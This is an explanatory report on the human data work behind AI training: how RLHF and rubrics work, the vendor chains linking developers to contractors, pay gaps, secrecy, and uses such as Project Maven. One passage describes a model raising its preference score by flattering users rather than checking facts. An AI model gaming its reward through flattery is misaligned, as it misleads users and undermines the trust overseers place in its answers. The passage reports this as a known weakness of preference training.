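# Gig Platforms as Suppliers of AI Training and Feedback Data

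## What AI developers buy from online workers

AI developers pay people to make, label, rank and check much of the data their models learn from. This is called data work, and the people who do it are usually independent contractors who find the jobs online. Some are lawyers or physicists, while others do tasks that require no specialist training.

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, begins its training without online workers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that the model first learns patterns from a huge body of unlabelled text, typically gathered from the web. Developers then use human work to turn that raw model into something that answers questions well. Driving and image systems also need human work, because somebody has to mark which shape in a picture is a pedestrian and which is a cyclist.

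### The products

AI developers buy recordings of workers speaking, and the instructions are sometimes odd. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026). One, an aspiring screenwriter, had to act out asking a chatbot for an exercise programme while cookware clattered in the background.

Annotation means adding labels to existing data, which may be another worker's recording. A former online tutor told Dzieza about listening to minute-long clips of dialogue, slowed to a tenth of their speed, and marking to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. Workers annotating pictures might draw a box around every stop sign.

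A demonstration is an answer that a worker writes for an AI system to imitate. On one project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, hundreds of people made up requests to a chatbot and wrote the ideal reply to each. Buyers sometimes also want the reasoning, so the worker writes out every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

In a preference comparison, the worker reads two or more AI answers to the same request and picks the better one. Almost anyone can do this for a birthday message, but comparing answers to a question about chest pain requires medical training.

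A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Developers keep their own rubrics secret, but *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) gives an example from a medical test published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The rubric scores answers to a request about an unresponsive neighbour. It gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and has 16 other criteria. The whole test contains nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics for a living said that refining one can easily take ten hours or more.

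### From a worker's choice to a trained chatbot

Preference comparisons shape the chatbot indirectly, through a second model called a reward model. The developer has the chatbot write several answers to each of many requests, and workers choose the ones they think better. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The developer trains it on the workers' choices until it generally scores the preferred answers higher than the rejected ones. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure alters the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This cycle repeats many times, and workers don't have to read the new answers. The method is affordable because a limited number of paid judgments can guide training on far more answers. Training also fits the chatbot to a prediction of what people would like, including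 any mistakes the workers made. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback can include ratings and rubric scores as well as comparisons.

### Where developers find the workers

Developers reach data workers through three kinds of business, which divide the tasks of recruiting, pricing and contracting differently.

| | Who finds the worker | Who sets the price | Who holds the contract |
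|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdwork marketplace, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | The buyer posts small tasks and workers pick them up | The buyer, task by task | The worker accepts the site's standard terms and does the task for the buyer as a contractor |
| Freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr | The client chooses a named seller for a whole job | Client and seller, by a listed price, a bid or negotiation | Client and seller, under the platform's terms |
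| Data vendor, such as Scale AI or Mercor | The vendor recruits and screens | The vendor | The vendor has one contract with the worker and another with the AI developer |

Buyers on Mechanical Turk are called "requesters". In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, who worked on the platform full time, lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among the tasks.

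A data vendor looks more like an employer, at least to the worker. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor advertises an hourly rate, an AI system interviews the applicant, and staff review the interview. The contractor then judges how well an AI system performs small professional tasks, such as drafting a legal brief, and the AI developer takes no visible part in the process.

In practice the categories overlap. Scale AI is a data vendor, but it also ran Remotasks, a site where workers claimed small tasks from a queue, much as they would on Mechanical Turk. But according to former Scale employees cited by Privacy International, pay on Remotasks rose and fell with the number of available workers and the urgency of the order, so neither the final buyer nor the worker set it.

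### From image labels to rubrics

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005. The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess machine that seemed automatic but had a person secretly operating it (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, 2026). Amazon's slogan, "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", also referred to people doing work that appeared automated. Businesses could send out tasks that software handled badly, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and receive the results as if from a program. At one time, more than 500,000 workers were signed up.

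Dzieza and Field credit Mechanical Turk with making possible the enormous datasets that proved machine learning's worth in the early 2010s. Thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats for these datasets, earning pennies. Self-driving cars then created demand for more exact labels, and companies such as Scale AI built their own work sites and annotation software to supply them. Amazon tried to follow in 2018 by repositioning Mechanical Turk as an annotation tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

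To build chatbots, AI developers needed people who could write. In 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which it had hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and rank answers. That same year, it approached Turing, a staffing agency that later made training data its business. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's rivals wanted the same kind of data, and supplying it became an industry.

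Preference comparisons, however, turned out to be a crude signal. A model can raise its score by telling users they have made an excellent point, which is much easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources. Developers could avoid this problem in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct or a program runs, and models improved quickly by trial and error. Developers then needed programmers to supply realistic problems. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a recruitment firm, for 1,200 software engineers.

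No program can check the quality of a legal brief or a consulting report in the same way. Developers therefore began paying lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics for grading such work. Industry insiders told Dzieza and Field in 2025 that developers were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Whether this can work for every profession is disputed. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI developer Cohere, objected that reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist. A longer rubric does not obviously solve that problem, since someone still has to decide how much each item counts.

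Mechanical Turk did not benefit from the boom. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the site on 30 July 2026 and scheduled it to close on 30 September.

### What developers buy in 2026, and what they spend

Much of the new demand from AI developers is for whole exercises instead of the labels or single answers they used to buy. An exercise consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. The place is often a reinforcement learning environment, which is a practice copy of real software. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* mentions imitations of Salesforce and Excel. Workers create the material that fills these environments. Mercor has had teams of bankers, teachers or lawyers spend days inventing a fictional company's emails, slide decks and forecasts, so that other workers could look for tasks in that setting that a model fails.

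Chinese developers are moving in the same direction. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $440, for one record of a user's actions in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a work scenario with the complete sequence of operations. Not all of this is data work in the sense used here, because an app company can sell records of its ordinary users' actions, and nobody paid those users to produce training data.

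AI developers still buy older products such as content tagging. In 2025 about 5,000 people on one Mercor project were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour, until the company ended the project and offered them the same job at $16. Pay for specialists has risen. In January 2026 Mercor's advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts; by October recruiters were offering attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are advertised rates, and a high rate is worth little to a contractor whose project stops after two days, as happened to one of Dzieza's interviewees.

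There are no good statistics on total spending. The best available estimate, which Dzieza and Field gathered from investors and industry insiders, is over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five AI developers. This is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, because people who sell data or invest in the sellers have reason to think the market is large.

Known vendor revenues are far below the insiders' estimate. Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025, including software and government business. Surge AI, another large vendor, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. The investor research site Sacra puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. The total for these three, which are among the largest vendors, is about $3.4 billion, but it mixes 2024 and 2025 figures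 and may count some money twice, since one vendor sometimes buys from another. Surge's later growth and the many smaller vendors could account for much of the difference, or the insiders' estimate may be too high.

Oxford Economics (2025) gives a narrower estimate in a study that Scale AI hosts on its website. It estimates the American annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024 and projects $10.3 billion to $19.0 billion by 2030.

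The evidence for 2026 is mainly about growth at individual companies. Mercor said it was paying its contractors about $2 million a day in January. By August it was paying 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That roughly matches the company's accounts. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to Qiezi (茄子) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, and two-thirds of its annualised June revenue of $2 billion is $3.7 million a day. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from AI model developers. The six largest Chinese AI developers also spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

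How long the spending will last depends on how well models transfer skills from one field to another. If training a model on accounting also enabled it to handle tax law, developers would need less human data with each generation. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued in 2025 that improvements were instead coming from datasets made for ever narrower uses. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Kang estimated that good human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computing. Palazzolo is less confident about the vendors, whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

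### Hidden buyers and hidden workers

Data work is called hidden partly because workers often don't know who or what it is for. Managers on Mercor projects refer to the buyer only as "the client", and workers can often only guess whose model they are training or for what purpose. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) describe the same problem in simpler jobs, where workers record their voices or upload photographs of their families without learning what kind of system the data will train.

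The public may not know that people do some of the work behind services that appear automatic. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for this undervalued labour. In the clearest cases, people do the work that a product is supposed to automate. Williams and Miceli cite workers in Madagascar who watched camera feeds day and night for products sold as AI-powered smart cameras. They also cite a survey of 2,830 European "AI start-ups" that found no evidence of AI in 40% of them. The survey is weaker evidence of hidden labour, because a company without AI may be running ordinary software.

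Chatbots are real AI, but the human part of their training gets little attention. Kang suspects a financial motive, since heavy spending on human data is hard to reconcile with developers' claims to investors that general intelligence is close and such data will soon be unnecessary. Vendors advertise their workers' credentials, and Surge AI boasts of Fields Medal mathematicians and Supreme Court litigators. But the vendors' advertisements omit who worked on which model, and the workers' contracts forbid them to reveal it. One Mercor agreement lets workers say in public only that they provided expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab".

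## How work passes from an AI developer to a worker

AI developers often order training data because they have found a weakness in a model. If a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds that its chatbot is poor at chemistry, it pays a vendor to find chemists. People across the industry described this sequence to Dzieza for *You Could Be Next*, which appeared in The Verge and New York Magazine. The request may pass from the developer's engineers through a vendor, a recruiter, a second contractor and a work site with its own brand name before it reaches a chemist, and information is lost at almost every handover.

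### From specification to delivery

The developer specifies what kind of data it wants and how much. It also knows which model the data will train, what that model gets wrong and whether earlier batches helped, but it tells the vendor little of this. "They want to keep us in the dark," a senior employee of a major vendor told Dzieza. Sometimes developers have little to tell because they don't know what data they need, and some are still comparing prices when a vendor has already trained a thousand people for the job.

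The vendor estimates how long each task will take, quotes a price and prepares instructions for workers. The project gets a code name, and the developer is called "the client". Workers who discover the client's identity may not reveal it, even to colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking this rule that they invent a second code name for use in online forums, so that a project called Raven becomes Poe. Workers know their own hourly rate but not what the developer pays, which is set in a separate contract with the vendor.

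A recruiter may leave out even the vendor's name. Katya, a pseudonym for one of Dzieza's interviewees, had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing, then found that AI had automated much of the work. She clicked on a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles that promised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to a Mercor page with instructions for an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. She suspected a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later she received an invitation to apply to Mercor. This time she looked the company up and worked out that it wanted her to produce training data.

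Dzieza does not explain how Crossing Hurdles and Mercor were connected. Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, so an outside recruiter may have posted the advertisement to earn one, but this is a guess. Katya took the interview, accepted a job, and joined a project already under way. Its managers never told her whose AI she was training or why.

Some orders pass through further companies. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that go through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Workers may then struggle to find out who is responsible for a missing payment, as the firm that owes the money may be in another country and have no physical office.

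The site where people do the work often has a different name from the vendor that owns it. Surge AI owns Data Annotation Tech, Scale AI owns Outlier, and Labelbox owns Alignerr. Someone who works on Data Annotation Tech could therefore read an article about Surge AI without realising that it concerned their own job.

On the site, the order becomes a queue of separate tasks. During Katya's second Mercor project, managers announced on Slack that new tasks would arrive in half an hour. When they arrived, everyone worked as fast as possible while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. Workers couldn't see how large the whole order was or whether another batch would follow. Some try to estimate a project's scale from clues, such as a reference to a team called Management Consulting World No. 133. On Data Annotation Tech, an empty queue can also mean that a worker has been dismissed, because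 the platform often drops people without telling them.

Finished tasks go to other workers for review. One person may write a rubric, another may grade the rubric, and a third may use it to score a chatbot's answers. Contact between these people varies. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), recalls queuing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the finished answer cannot know that its writer was hurrying to meet a shortened time limit.

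Once the vendor has enough data for a batch, it delivers the data, and the job stops while the developer tests how the data affects the model. Workers see only that the tasks have stopped. The developer may then change the specification slightly, which makes each task slower. The vendor's original estimate is now wrong, so the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that demands rose and pay fell as projects continued. Katya's third project was almost identical to her first, but she also had to find requests that the model would fail. She had the same amount of time for this harder task and earned $8 an hour less.

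Despite the secrecy, some workers know who the client is. The people tagging Instagram videos through Mercor knew they were working for Meta, which would have been difficult to hide.

### Users' conversations in the task queue

Workers can receive a good deal of private information about the buyer's customers through the chain, even though it hides the buyer from them. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The workers on this project, however, knew whose model they were improving.

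A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, which may include a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's answers. Under the instructions, answers should give accurate help in a clear and "appropriately warm" style. Following them also trains the model to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

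OpenAI removes the account name before a conversation reaches the dashboard. But some conversations appear below a "user memories summary", an overview of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which can include where in the world they live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, so they presumably did not expect a contractor to read it.

OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for personal details and deletes them. OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references, especially in short texts. This matters because a person can be recognisable from the combination of an illness, a job and a small town, even if none of the three is an obvious identifier. Contractors are instructed to report any personal information they come across, but by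 then they have already read it.

The evidence that the project exists is strong because Cox saw the instruction guides, Slack channels, rating system and several real conversations. There is no figure for how often private details get past the filter. Cox withheld the conversations to protect sources, so readers cannot judge how revealing a typical one is.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. Katya's second Mercor project involved rating what she took to be real people's conversations with a chatbot, many of them from Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. If they were real, those users' words had reached a contractor who did not know which company had supplied them. Each extra company that handles such material is another place it can leak from, and Mercor has already had a data breach.

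### How many companies stand in between

The most systematic public attempt to map these suppliers comes from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva (2026) searched media reports, trade union statements and companies' own publications for firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, although many recruit workers worldwide.

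The study can only include relationships that left a public trace, and Silva says the list is probably incomplete. Large developers have refused to name their suppliers, so the list can't be checked against an official one. Amazon's high number could mean that it uses more vendors than the others, or just that more of its vendors are publicly known. The count also doesn't measure how much work each vendor does. The five companies studied don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which have bought data from Mercor. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies active in data collection and labelling, so the true number of suppliers is likely to be well above 30.

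Even less information is available about working conditions. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford and in Berlin, has assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, too few to represent the industry. All four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise.

SOMO asked for comment before publication. Appen, an older vendor that runs a large crowdwork site, replied that new pay rates give all its contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. It also said that people on sensitive projects can get wellness support on demand, and that it does not tolerate forced labour. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said it had invested in improving contributors' experience. It said that contributors on its Remotasks site are independent contractors who choose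 their hours, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. Scale AI would not confirm that Amazon was a customer. Amazon referred SOMO to its standards for suppliers.

Scale AI's assurance about wages is hard to reconcile with a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times, which Silva cites. In it, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving division through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. The accounts may differ partly because, when a company pays by the task, the hourly figure depends on whether it counts the time workers spend reading instructions and waiting for tasks.

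A buyer can also go through a cloud company instead of dealing with a vendor directly. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends vendors such as Cogito and iMerit, and Google's cloud business partners with Labelbox. For years, Microsoft has hosted a crowdwork system that connects to Appen and Clickworker. Amazon says it screens its marketplace vendors, and its promotional material mentions cybersecurity, technology controls and whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that the screening covers pay or workers' rights.

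### Why developers use intermediaries

The best-documented reason is that demand changes quickly. A developer may need chemists this month, only organic chemists next month and then teachers to design school syllabuses. Hiring each group as permanent staff would make little sense. The vendor Appen has written that its customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities", which makes its revenue unpredictable. Vendors therefore keep a surplus of approved workers without promising them work. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

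There is also good evidence that secrecy between competitors matters. A specification reveals a model's weaknesses and what its developer plans to improve. Mercor has served both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals. If contractors could say whose model they had worked on, each developer could learn about the other's weaknesses by talking to them. Google's decision to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, described below, suggests that developers take this danger seriously.

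More rivals may soon share a vendor. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and wants more customers in the region, including Chinese AI developers, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Chinese developers already buy from American vendors. If the plan goes ahead, a Mercor worker who knows only that there is a "client" will not be able to tell whether that client is in the United States or China.

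The system clearly lowers labour costs, but it is harder to prove that developers chose it for that purpose. Large buyers keep several vendors and can shop around. TELUS, another supplier, has listed the loss of major contracts and pressure for lower prices among its business risks. Vendors can also look for cheaper workers. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor and several other data platforms, points out that Uber drivers have to be in the city where they drive, so they can organise there and push for local rules. If data workers did the same, a vendor could recruit in another country.

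Secrecy may hold down pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers' silence was, for AI developers, "like their pricing power". A chemist who cannot tell a new vendor about earlier projects, for example, cannot use that experience to ask for higher pay. The argument is plausible, but it is an insider's interpretation, and developers would want confidentiality even if it had no effect on wages.

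The remaining explanation is that developers want to avoid an employer's legal duties. When data workers went to court, Google and Meta denied that they were the employer and said their vendors were. Vendors classify many workers as independent contractors, who get no paid leave, overtime pay or unemployment benefits. Several lawsuits in the United States dispute this classification. None of this establishes that avoiding liability was the original motive, and no developer is likely to say publicly that it was.

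Changing demand explains why a developer would rather not hire chemists permanently, and rivalry explains why it hides its name, but neither requires the chemist to be a contractor with no paid leave. A staffing agency could employ people, keep its clients' names secret and move staff between projects, and some data suppliers work roughly this way. Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, employed the people who trained Meta's systems. One of them, whom Arends calls Grace, said that everything except timekeeping ran on Meta's own software. Even ordinary employment did not settle who was responsible, since Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it complied with Kenyan law.

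### What happens when a buyer leaves

A vendor may have hundreds of thousands of workers but only a few major customers. Silva found cases in which one client accounted for between 14% and 48% of a data supplier's revenue, so losing that client can seriously harm the supplier.

In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google had accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue. A year earlier, after complaints and a campaign backed by the Alphabet Workers Union, Appen's workers in the United States had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google told the Guardian that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Appen had to cut costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees. Nobody outside the company knows how many contractors lost work.

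There is no direct evidence that Google left because of the pay rise, although the order of events fits that explanation and "efficiency" could well include wages. The case does show that a successful pay campaign can give workers little protection if the buyer is free to move the job elsewhere.

Scale AI lost customers for a different reason. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company for about $14 billion, and it hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work (AFP, 2025). Meta's competitors now had a supplier almost half owned by a rival. Google quickly decided to cut ties, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data, and other customers followed. Google had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or roughly a fifth.

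A month later Scale AI announced that it would cut 14% of its workforce, or 200 full-time employees and 500 contractors. The company told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence connects the deal with contributors' pay or the amount of work available to them. That statement covers people who do tasks on its sites, not the employees and contractors in the announced cuts. Silva sees a connection in the sequence of events. Losing a fifth of its revenue probably reduced the amount of work Scale had to offer, but no public figures show contributors' earnings before and after the deal.

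A buyer's decision can affect workers within hours. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation into the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses capture. Sama's staff in Nairobi worked on AI for those glasses. Grace recalls that by about midnight on the day of publication, Meta had emptied all their task queues. On 16 April Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work there. Grace says staff heard that the investigation was the reason. Neither company answered Arends's questions, so this rests on the workers' account.

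### Pay, by country and skill

Pay for data work varies widely, even in advertisements for apparently similar jobs. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, collected from the platforms' public job boards. In the category of law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $12 at Welo Data, partly because the two companies recruit in different countries. Among jobs in this category open to people in the United States, the widest gap was still more than twelvefold, between $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

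In these comparisons, a category that contains both surgeons and bookkeepers will have large pay gaps even if every vendor pays fairly. The gaps are smaller in narrower categories but still wide. Across all countries, median rates run from $20 to $141 for law roles and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Platform and location clearly affect pay, but the listings don't show how much of the difference comes from skill.

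Surge AI has offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Uber, the ride-hailing company, also offers AI training gigs, and its chief executive says some require a PhD.

At the worker's end, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* describes Fuentes, a Venezuelan worker who competes with thousands of others on Appen for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents each. A WhatsApp group alerts her when tasks appear, and she has to run to her computer before they are gone.

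| Work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging data on Appen, Venezuelan worker | 5 to 25 cents a task | *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive* |
| Training Meta's AI as a Sama employee in Nairobi | About $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Training Google's AI through Appen in the United States | $14.50 an hour, after the pay rise | Silva |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor | $16 an hour, cut from $21 | Dzieza |
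| Software and IT roles, all countries | $30 to $110 an hour, advertised medians | AITraining.jobs |
| Advice from start-up chief executives, Surge AI | Up to $1,000 an hour, offered | Slashdot |

Grace worked from ten at night to six in the morning. If she worked five nights a week, her salary came to about $1.30 an hour. Skill cannot explain the whole gap between her pay and an American's. Fairwork surveyed crowdworkers around the world and found that those in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well or better.

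Richer countries do not always enforce a minimum wage either. Mercor cut pay on the Instagram project to $16 an hour, below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that the company would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the new rate. Many stayed because they needed the money.

Many of these jobs are also short. Fowler was hired for and dropped from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week, though the vendors' statistics may count both as data workers.

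### The case of Venezuela

Venezuela is the best-studied example of how an economic crisis can supply the industry with workers. Julián Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale, began studying the country after a colleague noticed that a large share of the web traffic to data-work platforms came from there and could not explain why. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that because of the pandemic, the fieldwork took place online in 2020 and 2021.

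Venezuela's economy collapsed, and by about 2018 its currency was almost worthless, so educated people signed up to online platforms to earn dollars. An article on the Pulitzer Center's website describes their labour as some of the cheapest ever available to data companies. The work provided income to people with no other options, but companies later lowered their pay, suspended accounts or closed programmes. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) also found that competition across borders pushes data workers' pay down.

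Wages also pass through intermediaries before they reach a Venezuelan worker. Posada interviewed 38 data workers about how they got paid, in research that Contexts' *shedding the wealth* summarises. The money went through the work platform, a digital or cryptocurrency service and often a local broker who exchanged it, and each took a fee. Earning in a foreign currency protected workers from inflation, but holding cryptocurrency exposed them to sudden falls in its price. Interviews on this scale are good evidence of how the fees arise, but not of how much the average worker loses.

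From March 2020 to April 2021, Scale AI's Remotasks site ran a programme called Remotasks Plus Venezuela, which offered training and a minimum hourly wage instead of the usual payment per task. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, in *How do platforms pay data workers?*, describe it as an experiment designed to attract people at a time of deep crisis. A small core of workers ended up doing most of the hours. The programme is evidence that a vendor can pay crowdworkers by the hour, although it doesn't show that doing so was profitable.

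In *Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) argues that these platforms extract value from inequalities that go back to colonial rule. The low pay and one-sided rules support a good part of that view. But many Venezuelans chose the work because the alternatives were worse, so a platform would not have helped them by leaving the country. Higher pay would have helped, and companies that could charge American customers in dollars could afford to pay somewhat more.

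### Who benefits

AI developers get data from almost any profession and can stop paying for it at short notice. Vendors have done well too, with investors valuing Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. Some workers also earn good money, including a playwright who told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month.

The industry argues that data work creates opportunities for people the public never sees. An Oxford Economics study commissioned by Scale AI put the number of people with direct "earning opportunities" at nearly 200,000, alongside 9,000 full-time jobs. That is more than 20 earning opportunities for every full-time job, and an opportunity could be a few hours' work. Many annotators described the work as a step towards a better career, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025).

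Whether a worker keeps getting work probably depends on what they know and how soon a model learns it. Dzieza spoke to a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had steady work writing rubrics for a year. By late 2025 he could hardly find a question the model couldn't answer, even about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Five months after the project ended, he was still looking for another, and the vendors were advertising for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.

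## What workers are told about the use of their work

Before accepting a task, a data worker might want to know who the final buyer is, what kind of system the data will train, what the buyer intends to use that system for, whether anyone may resell or reuse the data, and what risks the task carries for the worker. Workers can rarely infer one of these facts from another. For example, a worker who knows that the buyer is Google cannot tell whether the labels will improve a search engine or a military system, and even knowing that the system recognises faces would not be enough to work out whether it will unlock phones or identify protesters.

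### What companies usually disclose

Most vendors, like Mercor, withhold the buyer's name. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big tech should be held accountable*, projects very commonly carry only a nickname or a brief description, and workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. But three of the four people Bitter (2026) interviewed about their work for Uber's AI training business, in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, knew both the buyer and the product. They had worked on projects for Google, including one to add AI replies to search.

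Workers more often learn roughly what kind of system they are training, because some tasks are hard to do well otherwise. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) covers three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 sets of instructions and 55 interviews with workers, managers and buyers. On one platform, coaches warned that if a worker labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car would make the same mistake. Other instructions contained little more than a list of categories, such as six labels for the race of a person in a photograph.

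Workers can find it hard to discover how their work will be used, as task pages may give a reason that is accurate but uninformative. A former worker on the crowdwork site Figure Eight gave The Intercept (2019) a typical example: "Draw boxes around a certain product to help machines recognize it." If "product" were changed to "building", the same sentence could describe work for a map or for a system that chooses bombing targets.

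There is little sign that workers learn much about resale. A contract may cover it, but most of the Venezuelans Miceli and Posada interviewed had limited English and signed contracts, privacy policies and non-disclosure agreements they could not fully read. A confidentiality clause doesn't help either, since it restricts what the worker may reveal but not how the buyer may use the data.

Information about risk varies most. Amazon Mechanical Turk lets buyers restrict adult content to workers who have opted in, and Prolific, a crowdwork site popular with researchers, has a "sensitive content" setting. The instructions that Miceli and Posada collected contained plenty of warnings, but many were about being banned or going unpaid for poor answers. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP about spending whole days looking at crime scenes and zooming in on wounds to outline them, with no mental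 health support.

The most thorough preparation on record is for employees rather than gig workers. Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen's office in Cavite, in the Philippines, where people have a mental health screening and try 20 sample tasks before joining explicit-content projects. In April 2025 Appen also gave recruiters a standard procedure for explaining the risks and obtaining written consent.

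### Project Maven and Figure Eight

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to build AI that would help Air Force analysts sort drone video and choose targets. Google worked on it and needed labelled images to train its software to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. According to emails obtained by The Intercept, Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Engineers improved the instructions over the following month, and the project soon began to show results.

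The evidence about what workers knew is unusually good because it comes from the vendor, Figure Eight. In September 2018 Will Pleskow, an account executive there, confirmed the company's role in Maven and said that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. When The Intercept asked whether crowdworkers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not respond. The number of workers involved and their countries are not public, though the site had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States.

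Google's own employees found out about Maven and protested. Several resigned, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow had heard of no such concerns among Figure Eight's workers. But workers who drew boxes around buildings in late 2017 had no way of knowing the boxes were for Maven, so the lack of reported concerns is poor evidence that they approved.

### Toloka and Moscow's cameras

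Workers on Toloka, a crowdwork site that belonged to the Russian technology company Yandex, could often see the client's name. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) identified many tasks there for NTechLab and Tevian, two companies that supply facial recognition software to Moscow's surveillance system. Toloka had hosted such tasks since at least 2019.

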